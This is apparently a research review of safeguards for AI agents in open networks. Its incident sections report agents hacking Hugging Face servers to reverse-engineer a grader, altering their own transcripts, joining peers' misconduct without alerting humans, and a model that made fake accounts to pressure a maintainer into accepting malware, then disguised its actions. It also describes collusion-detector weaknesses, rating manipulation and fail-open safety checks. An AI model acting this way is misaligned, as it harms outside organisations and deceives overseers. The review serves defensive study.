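The panel scored 72.0% and its best judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. A retailer would therefore do about as well or better with the best auditor alone, but would first have to identify that auditor.

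Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Checking for missing customers is less ambiguous, so auditors might share fewer errors there. But adjusting for difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall, and the nine judges were also worth only two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Kohli cites, studied more than 350 models and found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

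Choosing auditors from different developers helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model judges to check labels for online shopping data, and the correlation of errors was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula above, five auditors from one family are equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes, while three from different families are equivalent to about 1.8. Even an unlimited number from one family could not exceed 1.9. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but unlike Kohli's panel, they did better than any single member.

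A panel whose models come from a few developers therefore offers much less protection than its size suggests. In an open network, the retailer may not know it has such a panel, because five auditors with five different owners may all rent the same model. Asking each auditor to attest to which model it uses would reveal the overlap.

Correlated errors show that judges fail on the same cases, but they do not show that judges are more lenient towards agents built on models like their own. Testing for such favouritism would require showing a judge identical work under different model names and comparing its verdicts.

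### What collusion detectors detect

Auditors may also secretly cooperate with the agents they inspect. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) examined detectors that look for such cooperation in a model's activations. They found three weaknesses in how researchers had tested these detectors, which had looked almost perfect in published results.

In the main experiment, simulated committees of three to eight agents talked for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a target option. Some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the target. In a second experiment, agents reviewed code.

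Some earlier tests scored the detectors after the vote, when the result already revealed who had colluded. A rule that flagged anyone who voted for the target separated successful collusion from honest discussion almost perfectly, but it detected no collusion before the vote, when a warning would still be useful.

Earlier tests also compared colluders only with agents that had never been told to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. They rebuilt AcMAS, whose code is not public. Their version mostly responded to the instruction rather than the decision to follow it, flagging 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. It also flagged 76% of agents that had an innocent reason to coordinate, compared with 19% of agents with no special instruction.

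In the cleaning job, a detector of this kind may flag the agent as hijacked even if the agent reads the instruction in the comment field and ignores it. The alarm would still be a useful warning that someone had tampered with the file, but it would be a poor reason to take the agent's stake.

The third weakness affects comparisons with auditors that read only the conversation. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so such an auditor had little to find. Two language models that read the discussion caught 10% and 25% of the attempts when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest groups.

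Activations contain some information about the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction, let each choose whether to follow it, and trained a detector on their choices. At the same limit on false alarms, it caught 45% of attempts, which is better than reading the conversation. But the detector requires access to the model's internals, which a stranger is unlikely to allow.

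### Measures taken from human institutions

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures that competition authorities have long used against secret agreements into five groups and suggests a version of each for AI agents. The last column of the table lists related tests on AI agents, several of which Cahyono summarises.

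| Measure | Example among people | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion for a cartel | Worked on simple pricing programs, much less reliably on language models |
| Leniency for whistleblowers | The truck maker MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Mainly a proposal |
| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators screen bids in electricity markets | Reduced coordination in simulated auctions when combined with limits on messages |
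| Market design | Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others secretly | More sellers reduced collusion, though not steadily |
| Governance | Agencies rotate their inspectors | Replacing one agent worked only after the reward had stopped |

Sanctions have the most evidence behind them. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues on pricing programs that learn by trial and error. The programs lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell close to zero as the penalty grew. These programs adjust directly to their rewards, while a language model's response also depends on what it remembers and how it interprets the penalty. This may be why Cahyono's fines had mixed results. Cahyono cites another study in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the agents' prompts but worked when the system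 enforced it.

Leniency would give immunity to the first agent that reports a secret agreement and hands over its logs, so each agent would risk being reported by its partner first. The rule depends on agents protecting themselves at the other's expense, whereas the models in the peer-preservation experiments often took risks to protect a partner. An owner who runs both colluding agents under Sybil identities can also exploit it by having the agent with the larger stake report the other, and so lose only the smaller stake.

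Cahyono tested rotation more directly. After some pairs had stopped insisting on complete logs, one agent in each pair was replaced with a fresh copy of the same model. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted work without the log, although its partner still did so in 56% to 99% of verdicts. While the reward continued, the newcomer often started doing so too. With GPT-6-Luna, both agents were accepting work without the log again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. The behaviour also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

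Rotation and sanctions also depend on identifying individual agents. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change a banned model by 1% and present it as a new one. Authorities can ban a company director by name, but nobody has settled how much an AI agent must change before it counts as a different agent.

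## What measurements of live networks and code show

In the experiments, researchers chose the agents, the safeguards and the attacks. Records from live networks show which safeguards people use, neglect or manipulate outside experiments. It is much harder to tell from these records what a safeguard prevented, because nobody can observe the same network over the same period without it.

### Who registered on ERC-8004

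Anyone can read the ERC-8004 registries, which makes them unusually easy to study. Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from their launch until 13 May 2026, along with the files the entries pointed to. They found 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
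| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

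Only about 12,000 of the agents, or 7%, had a valid registration file and declared a service for customers to use. The study's abstract calls these services live, but the researchers counted the services that agents declared. Some of the addresses may not work, so the true number may be lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never linked to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but the files were often copies. One description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on that chain. A retailer looking for an agent to clean a customer file would find far fewer candidates than the size of the registry suggests.

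An empty entry is not necessarily fake, because some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out later. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed on 6,909 of them, each to a different address. But most owners who added a file after registering did so within a day, so an entry that is still empty after a week will probably stay empty.

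Other studies of Ethereum found much the same. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents, all registered within about eight hours on launch day. Of these, 2,144 had a link to a file, but only 72 of the links led to a file that software could read. One address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, also found ownership and feedback concentrated in a few very active accounts. Its June preprint calls early adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". The agreement between the studies makes their findings more credible, but all three use the same public records, which don't show why owners registered agents and then left them unused.

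The evidence on payments is a little more encouraging. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 11.64 million x402 payments, so the payment protocol is clearly in use. But the number of payments between agents could be much lower. Xiong and colleagues point out that an x402 payment looks the same on a blockchain as any other transfer that uses the same authorisation method.

The validation registry was not yet in use for real jobs, so these measurements do not show how well independent validators would check an agent's work.

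### Who wrote the ratings

A reviewer needs a little cryptocurrency to pay the fee for posting a rating. Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing where this money came from. They found the address that first funded each reviewer, then the address that first funded that one, and so on. If several reviewers' funding led back to the same source, the researchers flagged them all. They also linked addresses across the three blockchains.

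The method flagged most reviewers on every chain, but a shared funding source does not prove that one party controls the reviewers. Two strangers who buy cryptocurrency from the same exchange may both receive their first funds from its address. Xiong and colleagues do not mention excluding exchanges, nor do they estimate how many honest reviewers they flagged. They also ignored funding from smart contracts, so they may have missed some real groups. The true share of Sybil reviewers could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

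Some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 made no transactions afterwards. On BNB Smart Chain, a single address funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total.

The effect of flagged ratings on an agent's score varied by chain. On Ethereum they raised scores, mostly for the agents a retailer would be most likely to consider, those with a valid file and a declared service. Of the rated agents in this group, 81% had flagged ratings. Where such an agent also had other ratings, the flagged ones raised its average by a median of 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Xiong and colleagues describe groups of reviewers that worked through long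 lists of agents, reusing the same scores and tags. Much of this looks like automated filling of the registry, and only some of it like promotion. In either case, a retailer can learn very little about the agents from the ratings.

### What it costs to change a score

The simplest way to read an agent's reputation is to average its ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating v moves the average to a target τ when

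v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

ERC-8004 accepts values as large as 10³⁸, so an attacker can always choose a rating extreme enough to distort an agent's average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

A limit of 100 on each rating would stop that attack, but inflating a score would still be cheap. Raising the average from m to τ would then take

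k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90, which would cost about 2.7 cents on Base. The median agent in the study needed only one. On Base, the median agent that had received identifiable payments had earned $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one rating.

These sums are tiny, and Xiong and colleagues did not test whether the manipulation cost any buyer money. A careful retailer could avoid the crudest attacks by counting only reviewers it trusts, but the outside services meant to identify such reviewers do not exist yet.

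Even honest ratings can be hard to compare. On Base, 764 rating values were above 100, and 730 of them recorded an agent's revenue. Some reviewers used the tag "reachable" for a yes-or-no answer and others for a score out of 100. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

Few reviewers offered evidence that they had used the agent they rated. Depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. During the study period, 93.8% of reviewers on Base made no payments of the type that x402 uses.

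### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes. A standard test would identify inactive agents so that search tools could hide them. Each tag would have a fixed unit and range. The registry would use a median or trimmed average instead of a plain average, and would limit each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent up to 1,181 times. Each rating would have to refer to a payment or task that software could verify. Influencing ratings would cost more as the money at risk grew, either because reviewers had to put up a stake or because those who had paid more were given more weight. A default filter would treat reviewers funded from the same source as one party.

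Nobody has tested these changes together. Requiring a real payment seems the most useful, because it would make 80 throwaway reviewers more expensive. But an owner can pay its own agent from a second account, get the money back and lose only the fees. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that included proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. This doesn't show that mandatory proofs would fail, because the registry doesn't check the proofs it receives now.

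A more serious problem is that an attacker who knows about the funding filter can fund each account through a large exchange. The filter must then either let those accounts through or treat thousands of the exchange's honest customers as one reviewer.

### Warnings between agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, provides evidence about a more informal kind of peer audit, in which agents can object when another agent posts dangerous advice.

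Manik and Wang (2026) studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*. They searched the posts for words that might prompt an action, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found at least one in 18.4% of them. They also sorted the comments by keyword, counting those with phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" as enforcing a norm. These comments made up a larger share of replies to posts with instructions than of replies to other posts. Hostile comments were rare under both kinds of post.

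This is weaker evidence that agents police each other than it appears. Manik and Wang give the shares only in a chart, and although they call the difference significant, they report no statistical test. Their score also measures instructions rather than danger, so "you should read this poem" would count. Agents are likely to use words such as "unsafe" and "risky" when replying to a post about running code, even if they are just discussing the topic.

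*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reached the opposite conclusion. It collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found "no evidence of agents enforcing community norms". A model trained to recognise arguments found disagreement in just 0.01% of the replies it classified. Agents cast only 1,084 downvotes on the 6.7 million comments. The ten authors who posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

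Both studies could be right, since warnings can be more common under instructions and still be very rare overall. The argument model was also trained on human debates, and it may not classify a brief warning as disagreement.

Agents do sometimes object, at least to an obvious nuisance. In February 2026, automated posts that created units of a Moltbook token flooded the site, with 356,389 on a single day. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 886 different posts about the flood in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, of which 305 were complaints. In one, an agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the token posts.

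Manik and Wang had no record of what agents did after reading an instruction, so a rebuke in their data is not evidence that it prevented an action. An agent could have run a harmful command before the warning appeared, ignored the warning, or never intended to run the command. In the larger study, about 60% of posts received no comments, so their readers got no warning from other agents. A monitor on the reader's machine could block a harmful command without waiting for another agent to notice it.

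It is also unclear how many of these posts and comments agents wrote on their own initiative. Zerhoudi and colleagues found strong signs of automation, including one account that took 58,995 actions with a median of 0.012 seconds between them, far too fast for a person typing. But an owner can tell an agent exactly what to post, or use a simple script without a language model, and timing does not distinguish these cases from an agent that chose its own words.

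The number of independent owners is uncertain too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to Moltbook agents, nearly all with one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. However, 71% of the accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many accounts, so the finding does not rule out the much higher concentration that security researchers reported, roughly 88 agents per person.

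### When Moltbook changed its rules

Moltbook's operators could also change how agents behaved by editing the instruction files that agents regularly download from the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to these files, compared activity before and after each one, and concluded that hard limits worked but general advice did not.

The clearest example is a limit the site introduced on 8 February, which allowed new agents no more than three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. By contrast, the files had long encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, with little effect. When the operators made upvoting an explicit part of the regular routine in March, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

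The limit on new agents may have had less effect than these figures suggest. Comments across the whole site peaked at 2.2 million in one day between 4 and 6 February and were below 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February, so new agents might have commented less even without the limit. They also still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, more than the permitted three, so the site probably did not enforce the posting limit strictly.

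It is also hard to isolate the effect of a rule against posts promoting cryptocurrency in the main community. The number of such posts fell by 83% in the week after the operators introduced the rule, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts declined as well. The operators could have isolated the effect by applying the rule to a random half of new agents and comparing the two groups.

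### Checks in agent software

Public records can show what agents did, but not which checks their software made. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for those checks in the code of 40 popular open-source agent systems, including OpenClaw, Codex and Gemini CLI. They found 496 places where a program calls a language model and uses its reply. Language models did most of the analysis, and human reviewers made 17,428 judgements to check it.

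Nearly half of the model outputs could determine what the program did next or run as code. In 73% of those cases, no person saw the output before it took effect, so the program's own checks matter a great deal.

The researchers found 5,017 constraints on these calls. The programs enforced 78% of them, either by checking a value in code or by giving the model no way to break the rule. The other 22% were only instructions to the model. These were concentrated in the prompt, where 67% of constraints were not enforced. The study found 268 unenforced rules about form that code could easily have checked. For example, the prompt in TradingAgents, a financial system, calls for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

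The 78% figure overstates how safe the systems are, because many of the constraints exist to keep the program running. After a model replied, programs most often extracted the usable text or handled errors. They checked much less often whether a value was on an approved list or within a permitted range.

Weng and colleagues therefore also worked out what each call needed. One language model described the call's purpose, and another listed the necessary constraints from that description, without seeing the code. The programs did not fully meet 63% of these constraints. They had checks in code both before and after 82% of the calls, but only 5.3% of calls met every constraint on their list. These figures depend partly on the researchers' standards, since another team might have drawn up shorter lists and found fewer gaps.

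Some of the faults are serious. Gemini CLI has an optional safeguard that uses a model to check whether an action complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the action. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, one component correctly decided to deny a click, but the code that carried out the click never read the decision. An owner could truthfully tell a retailer that either system has a safeguard, and a record of the safeguard's decisions in Skyvern would show the click as denied even though it was carried out.

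### Testing the missing checks

Most of the 1,697 gaps that Weng and colleagues found were harmless, but 290 lay where a bad reply could cause real damage. In 114 of those, the missing constraint would have prevented or limited the damage. These 114 gaps came from 60 underlying weaknesses. The researchers judged that 38 of the weaknesses needed an attacker, five needed only a mistake by the model, and 17 could arise either way.

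The researchers triggered 38 of the 60 weaknesses. The failure in the assistant JARVIS required no attacker. The model was supposed to choose from a list of tools, but the list was empty, and in all five runs the model invented a name that matched a real tool elsewhere in the system. The researchers could not trigger the other 22 weaknesses, in 15 cases because the model or its provider's safety system refused to produce the harmful reply. The tests used only one model, and a different one might not refuse.

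They then added the missing check for each of the 38 weaknesses and repeated the attack. The original attack failed every time, and 23 of the weaknesses were eliminated entirely. In three cases the repair only labelled outside material as untrusted in the prompt. The label worked in one case and failed in another. In the third, the attack had failed even without the label.

This is much better evidence of prevention than the records from ERC-8004 or Moltbook, because the researchers ran the same attack on the same program with and without the safeguard. They could do this because they had the code. In an open network, the cleaning agent's owner could remove the check, and the retailer would not know without an attestation.

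## What incident investigations found

Incidents are useful evidence because nobody has chosen the attack beforehand or prepared the safeguards for it. Three sets of investigations from 2026 cover incidents that happened while an AI company or a government institute was testing how well models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off for the test. None of the agents had a contract or a stake, and nobody had assigned other agents to audit them, so the cases do not test the full set of safeguards. They do show how agents reacted to each other's misconduct, how long people took to notice it, and how far investigators could trust the records.

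### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but the agents shared an internal store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical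 report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the secret answers another way, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. But OpenAI had not set up a grader that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

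Expecting an audit thus did not make these agents honest. They could not pass it honestly, so they worked on deceiving the auditor. A retailer that demands an impossible standard from a cleaning agent may get the same result.

### How the other agents reacted

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

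Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that objected or tried to alert a person.

| Reaction | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Refused to take part | One agent, which recognised the attack as malicious |
| Held back in part | One agent, which would not restart or delete Hugging Face's servers but continued investigating |
| Vetoed another agent's plan | One veto, of an email to a dataset's owner, which the other agent obeyed |
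| Considered alerting a person | Three to six agents |
| Alerted a person | None |

The first three rows are examples, so there may have been more such cases. The last two come from a search of all the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents that considered raising an alarm decided that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to reach anyone, and they did not look for a way. Some reported problems on the message board instead. One agent found a private key exposed in some logs and posted a request for urgent containment there, so its request went to the agents responsible for the attack.

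Judging by its name on the board, the agent that vetoed the email because it would deceive a researcher was also helping to break into Hugging Face. It had found working credentials and the first way to extract data from the company's servers. An auditing agent that objects to a minor breach may therefore still overlook or join a serious one.

These agents had much more in common than unrelated agents on an open network would. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. They were also all trying to get past the same grader. Their near-unanimity is therefore weak evidence about how agents with different models and owners would behave. But it is a warning about using copies of an agent to audit it, especially since models in the peer-preservation experiments protected other models even without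 a shared task.

### Rules that helped the attackers

The agents on the board developed rules much like those of a well-run organisation. An agent could own a file or a piece of work, and others could ask for a pause, veto a plan or call for a stop. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a backup but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It announced a countdown to allow time for a veto. When none came, it uploaded the backup, and the owner later thanked it.

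The agents coordinated well, but they did so to cheat the benchmark. Their rules prevented them from interfering with each other but did not protect OpenAI or Hugging Face, which had no say in the rules. One agent that had obtained access to a cloud service treated the absence of a "hold" as permission to explore what the access allowed. The rules also sometimes failed as checks between agents. An agent with a high-stakes proposal gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead when none of them answered.

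On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. Nineteen published keys and together signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even with a valid signature, the orders in these messages carried no authority from a principal.

Penalties might also have had less effect on these agents than the theory of stakes assumes. Many volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, because the results would help the others. Several believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an improper answer, so they had little left to lose. Other agents pressed them to volunteer, and one reluctant agent received a message saying that its sacrifice would save hundreds.

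However, the agents still gave some weight to their own interests. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment abandoned its own, more ambitious attempt because the experiment might have caused it to fail its task. A penalty could have deterred that agent, but probably not one that already expected to fail.

### Records under an agent's control

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts in places. The changes they found were small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different logs. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs, and checking its claims was not part of their work.

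Even the more reassuring account leaves a problem for auditors, because the agents tried hard to change the evidence. A tamper-evident log does not help if an entry was false when the log received it. The agent must therefore be unable to tamper with the software that writes the record, and the auditor needs a second record from another source for comparison.

To test whether their transcripts were complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched for the agents that had written them. They traced 93 to a specific action and another six to a likely author, so very few agents were missing. They still estimated that the transcripts included only a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

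Records from a second company also helped to identify the attacker. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside its network. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, and had seen the address of OpenAI's package store while investigating. In the cleaning job, the company that hosts the machine could supply the separate record of network traffic.

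### Alarms that did not lead to a stop

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and learned that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the store unavailable. Responders then discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, replaced it and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered.

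Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alarm about agents attacking its internal systems. That was nine days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face and more than three weeks after the first alarm.

In June, the tool detected the activity and people correctly identified its source, but they made the wrong decision about how to respond. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive an urgent alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This will cause more false blocks, but pausing a test usually does much less harm than a break-in at another company.

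OpenAI also tested some of its other safeguards after the event. The instructions and surrounding software it uses for Codex, its coding agent, could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

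These results suggest that runtime constraints could have prevented much of the harm. But OpenAI describes the first two results as preliminary and gives no false-alarm rate for them. It also already knew what kind of conduct to look for. Replaying recorded actions does not show how the agents would have responded to being blocked, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, though rarely about hiding from people.

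### AI agents as investigators

The outside investigators could not read everything themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. The investigation therefore tested AI auditors in practice, though it was not designed to measure their accuracy.

The investigators estimate that their analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free. An audit on this scale would make sense after a serious incident but not for every cleaning job.

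The auditing agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they examined. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The first auditor did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second auditor, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

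The second auditor had accepted the attackers' approval of each other as a sign of legitimacy. Wijk and colleagues did not catch an auditor lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though no person could have read so much material in the time available.

Access to records mattered as much as the quality of the analysis. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. This selected set contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators asked for more, and they learned that agents had altered some of the records only after receiving the nearly complete set on their third visit. They say OpenAI was open with them, but the company could remove non-public information from their report. They write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their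 conclusions.

A retailer's auditor should therefore not let the cleaning agent's owner choose which parts of the trace to show. The auditor could pick its own sample, or start from messages the retailer has received and ask for the trace entries that produced them.

### A maintainer who refused the code

In the second case, review by a person was the safeguard that worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing seven models on simulated computer networks in July 2026. It had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the filters that developers use to prevent cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in nine of the model's 43 runs.

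In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several false identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". After being challenged publicly, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

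The false accounts were Sybil identities, and they might have succeeded under a rule that accepts code once enough reviewers approve. In this case, a person with authority over the project could reject the code no matter how many accounts supported it. Isolation also helped, because a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an environment built to contain harmful programs.

AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One maintainer's refusal does not show how often reviewers would catch such code. The agent was pressuring someone who already had reason to be suspicious, while a busy retailer might have no reason to doubt a cleaned file.

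AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm, and the agents' transcripts then showed what had happened. No software had been checking the agents' actions against the limits of the test in real time, so the outside messages went through before anyone could block them.

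Stopping one agent might not have ended its influence. Mythos 5 left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. After a harmful agent is removed from an open network, its accounts and messages may still need attention.

### Asking the agent is not enough

AISI's staff then investigated why the model had behaved this way. AISI (2026) published the results in October, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. The researchers recreated the test in simulation, watched what models did and asked them about the limits of the task.

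Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in models from other developers, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

A retailer could therefore ask a cleaning agent whether selling the file would be wrong and get the right answer, and the agent could still sell it. Reading the agent's reasoning may not help either. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that false justifications can make monitoring harder, since the agent may appear to believe its actions are harmless.

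It is unclear how far the original agent thought it was acting in a simulation. In some runs, faulty instructions also led it to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent sometimes acted the same way when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### An incident found seven months later

The third case comes from Anthropic's own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner and run without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's released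 models have.

Ordinary mistakes by the people who set up the tests partly caused the incidents, and the models had been given false information about where they were. The affected organisations had still not authorised the access.

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after AI agents had searched about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It had gone undiscovered for about seven months and was found partly because an outside reviewer was going to see the records.

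Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is reassuring about the parts of the record that Anthropic searched, but four known cases are a small test of the method. A search that found all four could still have a true detection rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence, even if those cases were typical of all such incidents. Planting artificial incidents among the transcripts, as the retailer could plant errors in a cleaned file, would give a better estimate of how many incidents the search misses.
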